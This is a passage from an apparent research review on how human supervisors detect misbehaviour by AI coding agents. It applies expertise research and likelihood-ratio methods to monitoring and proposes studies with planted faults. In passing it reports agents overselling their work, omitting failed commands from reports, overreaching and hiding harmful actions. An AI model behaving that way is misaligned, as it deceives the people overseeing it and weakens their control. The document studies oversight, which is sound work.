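|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's permission experiment | Not selected for it | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's 400,000 sessions | Some, rated from transcripts | Yes | No |
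| METR's 2025 trial | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evans and colleagues' mammograms | Yes | Yes | Yes, but cancers |

The mammogram study is the closest model. Developers could agree to be tested at some point in the next few months, without knowing when. To test whether they catch bad commands, researchers could change only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did, so that nothing dangerous runs. To test whether they catch faults in code or false claims in a report, researchers could insert one into a separate copy of the project and reveal it before anyone merges the change.

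The faults would have to be rare, because frequent ones would make developers more watchful and could damage their trust in the agent, as Bainbridge feared. The study would also need unusual but harmless actions, comparable to the 50 healthy mammograms, to measure false alarms.

Such a study seems feasible. Suppose experienced supervisors catch 30% of dangerous commands and beginners catch 15%. A study would need about 120 planted commands in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one in every hundred prompts contained a planted command, each group would need 12,000 prompts, or 200 for each of 60 developers. Many developers would see that many within a week or two. The study would need somewhat more planted commands if each developer got several, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

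The researchers should measure experience separately from the session, for example by months of agent use and years on the project, to avoid the circularity in the transcript ratings. They could also ask developers beforehand how many faults they expect to catch. METR's survey collected accounts of agents that did something harmful and tried to hide it, which could suggest realistic faults to plant. But somebody noticed each of these cases, so the researchers would also need faults from traces where the supervisor noticed nothing.

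## Methods for eliciting cues from experienced supervisors

Someone has to put the cue behind a supervisor's hunch into words before anyone can test it. People who are asked "How did you know?" often give confident but wrong answers. Interviews about single incidents, thinking aloud and statistical analysis of many judgements can work better, and each reveals a different part of what an expert knows.

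### Why "How did you know?" gets poor answers

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In its best-known experiment, 52 passersby in a shop chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

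In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind when given a category. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as Tide being the best-known brand.

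Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked to explain a response answer with a plausible theory about what usually causes such responses. They tested a related case with 152 students, who read part of a novel with or without two descriptive passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the story's emotional impact, but most students who read them said the passages had increased it. Students who had not read the passages predicted almost exactly the same effects. An outsider could therefore have guessed most of what the readers reported about their own reactions.

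A developer who says she stopped an agent because it touched a test file may be repeating a well-known warning rather than reporting what prompted her. An interviewer could check this by asking developers who never saw the session what would have made them suspicious. If they give the same answer, hers is weak evidence of what prompted her. It could still be correct, because Nisbett and Wilson accept that people report causes accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

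The experiments don't show that introspection always fails. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report information they paid attention to. They attributed the inaccurate answers to questions about information people had never attended to, which forced them to guess. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. A shopper might correctly report comparing the last two pairs and preferring the second without knowing why it looked better.

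These replies suggest asking a supervisor what she was looking at and what she expected next, without asking why. They also suggest asking about one session at a time, because a question like "How do you usually notice trouble?" makes people combine many half-remembered sessions into a general rule. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked about developers' general habits, and one participant spoke only of a "sense of familiarity" with what agents get wrong. Finding the cues behind that familiarity would require questions about a particular mistake.

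### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview about one difficult event that the expert handled. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it while studying fire commanders. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, prefer unusual cases that a less experienced person would probably have got wrong, because these show the expert's skill most clearly. Experts handle routine cases so automatically that they have little to say about them, and a completely new problem makes even an expert a beginner.

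The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident, usually from the past three months. The expert then tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. Next, the two of them build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point, which often brings back more details and exposes gaps in the first account.

The interviewer then goes through the timeline again. At each point where the expert's understanding changed or another action was possible, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what the goal was, what other options there were, and whether the situation resembled an earlier one. Asking what would have happened without a particular action can reveal what the expert expected. The interviewer also asks how a less experienced person might have behaved and where they would most likely have made a mistake, which can bring out cues the expert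 considers too obvious to mention.

The method produces a list of cues, each tied to the situation in which it mattered. In a study of paramedics, the list covered signs of a heart attack that appeared before the standard symptoms, and it became the basis for a training video. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes the method's use with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems.

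The method depends on memory, and people remember dramatic events better than ordinary ones. An expert may also reshape the account to fit the outcome, and remember a cue as more obvious than it was. Klein and MacGregor found cues particularly hard to obtain for fast decisions based on recognition, which most resemble hunches. Even a perfect account of one incident doesn't show how often the same cue appears when nothing is wrong.

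### What neonatal nurses noticed

The model case comes from neonatal intensive care units, where experienced nurses sometimes recognised an infection before blood tests confirmed it but could not at first explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed 17 of these nurses with the critical decision method, asking about specific babies whose care had depended on the nurse's judgement.

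The interviews produced 70 cues, 25 of which were not in the medical literature of the time. These 25 included changes in muscle tone, eyes that looked "sick", swelling and problems with blood clotting. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so relying on general medical training could have misled a nurse.

A cue that is missing from the textbooks is not necessarily accurate. The nurses described babies who had mostly turned out to be ill, so the interviews could not show how many healthy babies had the same signs. The supporting grant's record on Grantome, a research funding database, describes a plan to have experienced and novice nurses evaluate the resulting profile. Their approval would show that the profile made sense to nurses, but comparing its cues with later test results would give stronger evidence of accuracy.

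Militello (1995) later studied how nurses recognise a dangerous bowel disease in newborns, in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*. She interviewed 14 nurses whose managers considered them experts and five with one to three years' experience in neonatal intensive care. Each interview took up to two hours. She asked nurses for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, one in which they had suspected it wrongly, and one in which they had missed the early signs. Asking for the last two partly corrects the bias towards successful hunches.

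Textbooks listed the signs of the disease, but often without separating early signs from late ones. The nurses interpreted the signs in combination. Most babies on the ward have early signs at some point, such as a slightly larger belly, so one or two only made the nurses watch more closely. If two or more appeared together with signs of infection, the nurses usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard belly, meant the baby needed immediate attention. Supervisors of agents may well use ordinary signs in the same way, so an interviewer should ask which other signs were present and in what order they appeared.

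Militello found few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses, and suggested that two years may be enough to learn these strategies. Five people are too few to show this. The interviews may also have captured knowledge that all the nurses shared and missed whatever made the experts better.

Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Early Recognition*, used 14 Critical Decision Method interviews to design simulated training cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a literature review, found only eight separate nursing studies that used the method, five of them about cues.

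### Thinking aloud

An expert who thinks aloud reports thoughts while doing the task, and so has less time to forget them or invent reasons. The researcher records the session, divides the speech into short statements, and sorts them by what the expert was attending to.

A supervisor should be given a simple instruction to say whatever comes to mind and, if she falls silent, only a reminder to keep talking. According to Ericsson and Simon, saying what is already on one's mind changes one's thinking very little, but being asked to explain or select thoughts can change it. They give the example of drivers who must report every traffic hazard they notice, and who therefore have to keep checking whether what they see counts as one. A supervisor told to mention anything suspicious would similarly start looking for suspicious things.

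Thinking aloud shows what a person looks at and in what order, including signs she considers and dismisses. She may not mention the dismissed signs in a later interview, because suspicions that came to nothing are easy to forget. The method's main weakness is that experienced people recognise familiar problems too quickly to have much to report. A developer may say "no, that's wrong" and press Escape without saying what cue she noticed.

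Real incidents are hard to schedule, which is one reason Klein and MacGregor interviewed people afterwards. Recorded agent sessions partly solve this problem. A researcher can replay one at its original speed to several supervisors who haven't seen it and compare where each becomes uneasy. However, people watching a stranger's project know less about it and have less to lose than its owner.

### Policy capturing

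In policy capturing, a researcher infers an expert's cues from their judgements, without asking for an explanation. The researcher asks the expert to judge many cases that differ in known ways, then uses regression to estimate how much each feature affects the judgements. Lewis Goldberg used this kind of analysis to build his formulas that imitated clinicians.

Suppose a supervisor reads 80 short descriptions of agent sessions and rates how suspicious each seems from 0 to 10. The descriptions vary in whether the agent edited a test, how many unrequested files it changed, and how many minutes it ran. An invented result might be:

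suspicion = 1 + 4 × (test edited) + 0.5 × (unrequested files) + 0.02 × (minutes)

"Test edited" is 1 if the agent changed a test and 0 otherwise. A ten-minute session with an edited test and two unrequested files would score 1 + 4 + 1 + 0.2 = 6.2. The supervisor may have said beforehand that long runs worry her most, but an extra hour adds only 1.2 points, while an edited test adds 4. Policy capturing can reveal such differences between what people say they rely on and what affects their ratings.

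Researchers can estimate weights only for the features they include. If a supervisor is reacting to which file the agent opened, and the descriptions omit that detail, analyzing them will not reveal it. Interviews should therefore come first, to supply the candidate cues.

A simple formula also adds up the effect of each cue separately, whereas the nurses reacted to combinations. The researcher can add a term for two cues appearing together, but each extra term requires more judgements. In real sessions, long runs also tend to have more edits, so the two effects are hard to separate. The researcher can vary run length and the number of edits independently in invented descriptions, but these may be less realistic. Even if a formula predicts the supervisor's ratings well, it may not describe how she thinks, and it may be poor at identifying misbehaviour.

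### Turning experts' clues into a detector

If researchers know the right answer for every case, they can test how much of an expert's skill a written description captures. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) did this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, using 300 articles, half written by people and half by language models. Noticing misbehaviour is a different skill from recognising machine-written text, but eliciting the cues raises similar problems.

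On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, hardly better than guessing. Five people who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and about 3% of the human ones. Both groups were confident in their answers, averaging 4.0 out of 5 for the first group and 4.4 for the second. The five frequent users went on to judge all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once.

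The researchers gave participants no feedback during the study. Participants had probably gotten feedback from their earlier practice, since people who ask a model for a text know that the model wrote it.

The frequent users explained every decision, mentioning vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. Each also had favourite clues. Only one noticed the names models tended to choose, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. This is a good reason to interview several supervisors, because each may notice something the others miss.

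One of the five was misled by OpenAI's o1-pro, which often used contractions and informal expressions. This person had not mentioned formality on the previous two sets, but mentioned it in 67% of explanations for o1-pro's set, wrongly taking informal wording as a sign of a human writer. The person's hit rate fell from 93% on the previous set to 17%, and was zero on a further set in which o1-pro was told to sound human.

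Before generating these disguised articles, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for and combined the lists into a guidebook. They also tested whether language models could use the guidebook to judge the articles. The table compares GPT-4o's results with those of the experts and Pangram, a commercial detector trained for this task.

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hit rate on disguised articles |
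|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Pangram, in its mode for disguised text | 99% | 3% | 97% |
| GPT-4o without the guidebook | 71% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4o with the guidebook | 76% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-4o with the guidebook, reasoning step by step | 78% | 11% | 3% |

When GPT-4o did not reason step by step, the guidebook helped it catch seven more machine-written articles but also made it wrongly flag three more human-written ones. The guidebook may mainly have made the model more likely to label any article machine-written. When OpenAI's o1 reasoned step by step, the guidebook reduced the share of machine-written articles it caught in four of the five sets.

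The experts may have used clues they didn't write down, or the models may have been unable to apply some of the written ones, such as whether an article felt original. The results are consistent with either explanation. The disguised articles were also an unusually hard test, because Russell and colleagues had told o1-pro to evade a detector that followed this same guidebook. Newer models might use the guidebook better, but the experts' list of clues was not enough to make these models judge as well as the experts did.

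### What session logs add

Interviewers who study nurses or firefighters have to rely on people's memories to find incidents, but agent supervisors leave logs. An interviewer can search last week's logs for an interruption or a complaint, which shows that the supervisor had noticed something by then, and start the interview there while the memory is fresh. The log also supplies the timeline, including commands the supervisor has forgotten.

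A supervisor may notice the first sign of trouble before she pushes back, because people often wait to see whether the agent will correct itself. The log doesn't record when she noticed it or where she was looking, so the interviewer still has to ask. Interviewers can skip cases where the supervisor pushed back only because she had changed her mind about the task.

Logs also make it easier to find all three kinds of case that Militello asked about: correct suspicions, mistaken suspicions and misses. The interviewer can find suspicions by looking for places where the supervisor pushed back, then use the results of later checks to tell which were correct. To find misses, the interviewer can trace a bug report back to a session in which the supervisor said nothing.

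### A short protocol for one incident

The following protocol is an illustration with invented details, and nobody has tested it. It shows how an interview of about an hour might go with the developer who asked for a one-line fix, felt that something was off when the agent opened its ninth file, and pressed Escape.

1. **Choose the incident.** The interviewer finds the interruption in the log from two days ago. The request was to correct the rounding of invoice totals. No command had failed, so the developer must have reacted to something less obvious than an error message.

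2. **Hear the story before opening the log.** The developer says the agent was "wandering about". The interviewer writes down her words and doesn't suggest any reasons.

3. **Build the timeline.** They open the log together, but only up to the interruption, so that later events don't colour her memory. The agent read the rounding function in its third file, then opened five more invoice files and finally the tax settings. She marks the sixth file as the point where she first felt uneasy.

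4. **Ask what she saw and expected.** At the sixth file, she had expected an edit, because the agent had already read the faulty line. At the ninth, she noticed the word "tax" in the file name.

5. **Change one detail at a time.** Would she have stopped the agent if the ninth file had been another invoice file? Probably not. What if it had opened the tax settings fourth? She would have stopped it then. The number of files seems to matter less than which file it was. Her answers are still guesses about herself, so the interviewer treats this as a hypothesis.

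6. **Ask what a newcomer would have missed.** A new colleague might have taken the extra reading for thoroughness, she says, without knowing that every country's price calculation uses those settings.

7. **Look for a mistaken alarm and a miss.** She remembers stopping another agent for opening the same settings when the fault really was there. She also remembers a session in which an agent changed a shared currency file and she noticed only after a customer complained.

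8. **Write the cue so that someone else can apply it.** The interviewer's draft reads: "After reading the faulty code, the agent opens a settings file that other features use and that the request doesn't mention." Two people who don't know how the sessions ended then look for the cue in the same 20 traces. If they often disagree, the wording is too vague. When two people coded part of Militello's interviews, they agreed well on the cues (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on the nurses' actions (0.50).

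## Testing whether a cue predicts misbehaviour

A cue may not predict misbehaviour even if two people always agree on whether it appears in a trace. For example, an agent may open a shared settings file just as often in good sessions as in bad ones. Testing a cue therefore requires counting how often it appears in each kind of session.

### From an alarm to a probability

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. It shows how much an alarm should change a supervisor's belief that the agent is misbehaving. A ratio of 1 means the cue is equally common in misbehaving and harmless sessions, so an alarm carries no information.

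The calculation uses odds, which compare the number of misbehaving sessions with the number of harmless ones. If 18 sessions in 1,000 involve misbehaviour, the odds are 18 to 982, or about 0.0183. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after an alarm:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a supervisor wants to catch severe overselling, and it occurs at Transluce's rate of 1.8% of sessions. The cue is that the agent edited the code after its last test run. Nobody has measured this cue, but suppose it appears in 60% of the sessions with severe overselling and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5 = 12. The prior odds are 0.018 ÷ 0.982 = 0.0183, so the posterior odds are 0.0183 × 12 = 0.22. Dividing the posterior odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.22 ÷ 1.22, or about 18%, that a session with the cue contains severe overselling.

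The same result appears in a count of 10,000 sessions.

| | Overselling | No overselling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 108 | 491 | 599 |
| Cue absent | 72 | 9,329 | 9,401 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

More than four in five alarms are false, but the cue still saves a lot of time. If each check takes five minutes, a supervisor who checks only the flagged sessions finds one case of misbehaviour for every 28 minutes of checking. Checking sessions at random would take more than four and a half hours per case.

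The cue's absence is much weaker evidence than its presence. It lowers the probability of overselling from 1.8% to about 0.8%, so a supervisor who relaxes because the cue is missing is relying mostly on the low base rate.

### Adding a second cue

Suppose the agent's report leaves out a failed command in 50% of sessions with overselling and 10% of the others. This second cue has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the two cues are independent, their ratios multiply to 60, and a session with both has a 52% probability of overselling. Requiring both cues lowers the hit rate, because only 54 of the 180 cases show both.

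Two cues are independent only if the first does not make the second more likely among sessions with overselling, and the same holds among harmless sessions. Many pairs of cues are not independent. Suppose the second cue is instead that the agent was still editing in its last three steps. This cue might also appear in 50% of the sessions with overselling and 10% of the harmless ones, but an agent that edits late has often edited after its last test run, so the two cues tend to appear together.

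If the second cue appears in 60% of the bad sessions that already show the first cue, and in 40% of the good ones, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The probability of overselling is then about 25%. A supervisor who multiplied 12 by 5 would estimate 52%.

Tang and colleagues found that misread requests and overreach occurred in the same session 1.39 times as often as they would if they were unrelated. The figure was 1.20 for faulty code and false self-reports, but only 0.71 for broken constraints and faulty code. Although these figures describe breakdowns rather than cues, a supervisor who sees signs of both overreach and a misread request may be counting some of the same evidence twice. Counting how often both signs appear together in good and bad sessions is safer than multiplying a separate ratio for each sign.

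### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

The best precedent for testing a hunch comes from family medicine. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed 3,890 visits by ill children to doctors in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the child's history and examination, and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. A panel that had not seen these answers later decided which children had a serious infection.

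Doctors had judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had had a gut feeling about two of those six, a hit rate of 33%, and about 44 of the other 3,363, a false alarm rate of 1.3%. Dividing the unrounded rates gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5.

That ratio is impressive, but it depends on two children. If the doctors had missed one of them, it would have been about 13, and if they had caught one more, about 38. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Serious infections were also so rare that only 2 of the 46 gut feelings, or 4%, were correct. That rate may still be acceptable when the alternative is a missed case of pneumonia and each false alarm leads only to a second look.

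Across all 3,890 children, doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of the 21 serious cases and 107 of the 3,869 others, so the feeling was 22.4 times as common in serious cases. This estimate rests on more cases, but it is less relevant to hunches because doctors could already see that many of these children were seriously ill.

The researchers also looked for the cues behind the gut feeling. Among the common cues, the strongest was the parents' concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. Convulsions, weight loss and a child who didn't laugh also made a gut feeling more likely. The recorded features explained only about a third of the variation, so much of the feeling remained tacit. More experienced doctors less often had a gut feeling that went against their own assessment, and when they did, it was no more accurate than a less experienced doctor's. Van den Bruel and colleagues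 suggest that experienced doctors had learned to include the cues in their ordinary examination.

One weakness is that doctors referred children more often when they had a gut feeling. Those children then had more tests, which may have revealed infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The researchers point out that the ratio was similar among children who had seemed well and so weren't referred at first.

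### Later tests with weaker results

Two later studies found much lower ratios. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed children with coughs and other respiratory infections in England. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, studied children with fever in a hospital emergency department in Riga. The English study's ratio is calculated here from its counts.

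| Study | Gut feeling among serious cases | Gut feeling among other children | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, illness judged not serious | 2 of 6 | 44 of 3,363 | 25.5 |
| Turnbull and colleagues | 30 of 78 | 1,676 of 8,299 | 1.9 |
| Urbane and colleagues | 23 of 46 | 19 of 116 | 3.1 |

The studies measured slightly different things. The English study counted any hospital admission for a respiratory infection within 30 days as a serious case. English doctors also reported a gut feeling for 20% of the children, compared with 3% in Flanders, so many probably used the phrase for any child who looked ill. But when Turnbull and colleagues counted only gut feelings about children with low severity scores, they still found no clear link with admission.

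The gut feeling also added little information beyond signs that anyone could write down. Once Turnbull and colleagues accounted for signs such as wheezing, the gut feeling no longer helped predict admission. In Riga, 21 of the 23 children about whom the gut feeling was correct had at least one recognised danger sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. A supervisor's hunch about an agent could likewise be accurate but add nothing to a short checklist.

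Doctors who act on a hunch may also change the outcome. In the English study, they prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the others. If the antibiotics kept some children out of hospital, some correct hunches would look like false alarms. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because two other studies found that antibiotics didn't reduce admissions. The problem is harder to dismiss for supervisors of AI agents, who often act on a hunch by stopping the run.

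Urbane and colleagues also tested the opposite feeling, that the child had nothing serious. Of the 46 children the doctors felt reassured about, 2 had a serious bacterial infection, compared with 44 of the other 115. Reassurance was informative, but the doctors had just examined the child. A supervisor may feel reassured after reading only a report. The supervisor's reassurance can be tested in the same way, by checking a sample of the sessions in which they saw no reason to look further.

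Cues can also be combined to miss as few cases as possible. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that raises an alarm if a child has any one of four features: a doctor's gut feeling, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, or diarrhoea between the ages of 1 and 2½. It catches 97% of serious infections but raises a false alarm for 13% of other children, so its likelihood ratio is only about 7.5. Someone reviewing changes to a payment system might likewise prefer to act on any one cue, while someone with hundreds of prototypes to review might wait for two.

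### Nurses' worry about their patients

Nurses see the same patients for hours, so they have more chances than a family doctor to notice a change. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four hospital wards to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever their worry changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts.

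On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed to move to intensive care. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a move within 24 hours, and a score of 4 alone had a ratio of 40.4, so the scale gave more information than a yes or no would have. Only about 6% of patients with the highest score moved to intensive care within a day.

The researchers also had three reviewers, who didn't know the scores, examine 492 cases in which a nurse had suspected that a patient was getting worse. At least two reviewers agreed with the nurse in 77% of them. The figure was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the rest. But the reviewers examined only cases that a nurse had flagged, and the study has no record of patients who got worse without a nurse noticing and then recovered on the ward. The 77% is therefore the share of alarms that were real, and it isn't known how often nurses notice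 when a patient gets worse but recovers on the ward.

The nurses' worry may also have contributed to the outcome it predicted. When their score rose to 3, they called a doctor or other clinician in 97% of cases, and that call could lead to a transfer. The clinicians had not been formally told about the scores, but a nurse could convey worry over the phone without mentioning the score.

Nurses' worry is based on observable signs. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviews 18 studies and lists 37 of these signs, including noisy breathing, a slight change of colour and a patient who pulls at tubes. It also reports that worry can come before any change in the routine measurements. However, *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that many hospital warning systems include nurses' worry although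 its meaning isn't always clear.

Even an accurate cue may not help, because people have to act on it in time. One system that has helped is CONCERN, which calculates an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses check on a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Nurses therefore don't have to report a feeling. AMIA, a medical informatics association whose members led the work, reports that patients in a trial across two health systems had a 35.6% lower risk of dying when the system was in use. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* describes the developers' plan to check which of the nurses' habits predicted a patient's course before showing any of them to the care team.

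### Code smells

Programmers have already tried to turn their own hunches into software. In the late 1990s, Martin Fowler was writing a book on refactoring, or improving the structure of code without changing what it does. He could explain how to refactor but not when. Kent Beck, who later listed warning signs for agents, suggested describing the "when" in terms of smells. They wrote a chapter on smells together, which now lists 24, including duplicated code, long functions, mysterious names and "shotgun surgery", where one change requires small edits in many places.

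They deliberately gave no precise criteria, because in their experience "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition". They wanted readers to develop their own sense of how many lines are too many. A program can't do that, so the builders of detection tools had to choose thresholds. Research then concentrated on detection. A review of work up to 2009 found 39 papers on smells and refactoring. Nearly half were about detecting smells, and only a handful examined whether smells did any harm.

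It is unclear how well developers agree on what counts as a smell. Paul and colleagues say agreement is low, but one study they cite in support suggests otherwise. Two people checked problems that tools had flagged in AI-written code and agreed on 91% of them (0.82 when corrected for chance). The study left out smells involving structure and names, which probably require the most judgement. The two people's agreement also didn't mean the tools were right, since both confirmed only 63% of the flagged problems.

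The evidence that code smells do harm is weaker than many programmers would expect. For *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2012) hired six professional developers to work on four systems that did the same job but came from different companies. Each developer made the same three changes to two of the systems over three to four weeks, while software recorded the time spent on every file. After the researchers adjusted for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 smells was associated with more work, and one, in which a class makes little use of what it inherits, was associated with less.

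File size and the number of changes explained almost all of the differences in effort that the analysis could explain. Sjøberg and colleagues also found that smelly files were on average twice as long as the others, so a smell detector was partly detecting long files. Adjusting for the number of changes may have hidden some of the harm, though, because if a smell causes developers to redo their work, it also increases the number of changes. Six developers are also too few to rule out small effects.

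Studies of faults have mixed results. *Some code smells have a significant but small effect on faults* (Hall, Bowes and colleagues, 2014) tested five smells in three open-source systems.

| Smell | Relationship with faults |
|---|---|
| Switch statements (the same choice between cases, repeated in the code) | None in any system |
| Message chains (code that goes through several objects to reach one) | More faults in two systems, but fewer when the chains were in larger files |
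| Data clumps (values that keep appearing together) | More faults in one system, fewer in two |
| Middle man (a class that mostly passes requests on) | Fewer faults in one system |
| Speculative generality (code for needs that may never arise) | Fewer faults in one system |

Where a smell did matter, its effect was always under 10%. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a recent review of 38 studies, found that smells in the overall design predicted faults more consistently than smells inside single functions. Grading smells by severity generally worked better than recording only whether they were present, as was also true of nurses' worry.

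Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the detectors. *On the diffuseness and the impact on maintainability of code smells* (2018) criticises earlier studies for relying on automatic detectors, whose errors can distort the results, and for ignoring how common each smell is. The 2018 study instead used 17,350 manually confirmed smells. Detections of a cue for agent misbehaviour need the same manual check, because otherwise a poor result could mean either that the cue is worthless or that the software often fails to recognise it.

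Programmers used Fowler and Beck's list of code smells for years before anyone compared it with a simple line count as a predictor of faults. Fowler and Beck never offered the list for that purpose, and a smell can still be a good reason to tidy up code.

### The bias from checking only suspicious sessions

Supervisors tend to investigate the sessions that look bad. In the example with 10,000 sessions, a supervisor who checks only the 599 alarms finds 108 cases of overselling but misses the 72 that didn't show the cue. Because every case she knows about showed the cue, its hit rate seems perfect.

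Checking some sessions without the cue doesn't solve the problem if she simply adds them to the count. Suppose she checks 5% of the 9,401 sessions without the cue and finds 4 cases of overselling and 466 harmless sessions. In her records, the cue now appears in 108 of 112 bad sessions (96%) and 491 of 957 harmless ones (51%). These figures give a likelihood ratio of 1.9, although the true ratio is 12. She would overestimate the share of bad sessions that the cue catches, but still conclude that the cue is nearly useless.

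She can easily correct the bias if she chose the extra sessions at random and knows what share she checked. Each session in a 5% sample stands for 20, so the 4 missed cases represent about 80. That makes the estimated hit rate 108 out of 188, or 57%, which is close to the true 60%. The correction fails if she picked the extra sessions because a customer complained or something else looked odd.

Medical researchers face the same bias when only patients who test positive get the definitive test. The log studies of coding agents have a version of it too, because Tang and colleagues recorded a breakdown only if the developer objected. Any cue that developers already watch for will look more predictive in such data than it is, because they are more likely to notice the misbehaviour that comes with it.

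### A sound test for one cue

One cue, from the interview about invoice rounding, is that the agent opens a shared settings file the request doesn't mention. Before looking at any results, the researchers should write down exactly what counts as a shared settings file and what kind of misbehaviour the cue should predict. If they adjust the definition until it fits the sessions they have, they need fresh sessions to test it on. They also need fresh sessions if they try many cues at once, because about two out of 40 useless cues will pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck.

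The researchers should then draw sessions at random from all the agents' work, including those that ended with a "thanks". Software can mark the cue in each trace. To test a supervisor's feeling, they would have to ask the supervisor for a rating during the session, perhaps from 0 to 4 like the nurses', and store it before anyone knows how the work turned out, because people who learn that a session went badly tend to remember having had doubts.

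Other people should decide which sessions involved misbehaviour, without knowing the ratings or which cue is under test. This is harder with agents than with children, because anyone who reads the trace will see the agent open the settings file. Researchers can reduce the problem by basing the label on separate evidence, such as whether the original tests still pass or whether the project's owner, shown the full list of changes, objects to any of them. The criteria for the label must also exclude the cue. Nanda and colleagues counted three or more similar tool calls in a row as a sign of a loop, so their labels couldn't fairly test whether repeated calls predict loops.

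Small labelling errors greatly distort a cue's measured hit rate when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the labellers find all 180 cases of overselling in 10,000 sessions but also wrongly label 2% of the harmless sessions as overselling. That adds 196 false cases, which is more than the number of real ones. A cue with a true hit rate of 60% would then appear to catch only 31%. Every session labelled as misbehaviour therefore needs a second reader.

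The rarer the misbehaviour, the larger the study also has to be. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about 18 cases of severe overselling, and an estimated hit rate of 60% could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. Measuring it to within 10 points would take about 90 cases, and so about 5,000 labelled sessions. Labelling every session that contains the cue, but only a random sample of the rest, saves much of this work. However, the estimate then depends heavily on the few cases in that sample that the cue missed. If a sample of 1,000 of the 9,401 sessions without the cue contained 4 missed cases, the estimated hit rate would be 74%, and if it contained 12, the estimate would be 49%.

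The cue also has to predict misbehaviour better than a simple measure does. For code smells, the simple measure was file size, and for gut feelings it was a list of visible signs. For agents, it might be the number of changed files, or the length of the run, which partly reflects how hard the task is. The researchers should compare sessions of similar length that change a similar number of files, and check whether those with the cue still go wrong more often.

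Finally, they should repeat the test on a newer model, using the same definition. In the study by Russell and colleagues, one expert who had caught nearly all the machine-written articles missed most of those from a different model. The ratio for gut feelings also differed a lot between the Flemish and English results, even though children's illnesses change far more slowly than AI models.

### What the existing agent studies meet

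No published study of agents seems to meet all of these requirements, but several meet some of them.

| Study | Sessions chosen regardless of suspicion | Labels independent of the cue | Alarm fixed before the outcome was known | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 20,574 real sessions | Yes, but from volunteers | No, a label requires an objection | No, the model read whole sessions | None |
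| Srinivasan and colleagues, early signs of failure | No, pairs of successful and failed attempts | Yes, whether the agent solved the task | Yes, from the early part of the trace | Another attempt at the same task |
| Anthropic, dangerous permission prompts | No, one planted command per session | Yes, the researchers planted the command | Yes | A classifier on the same commands |
| Luo and colleagues, flaws in research projects | No, half the cases had a flaw | Yes, the researchers knew which cases had a flaw | Yes | The paper without the logs |

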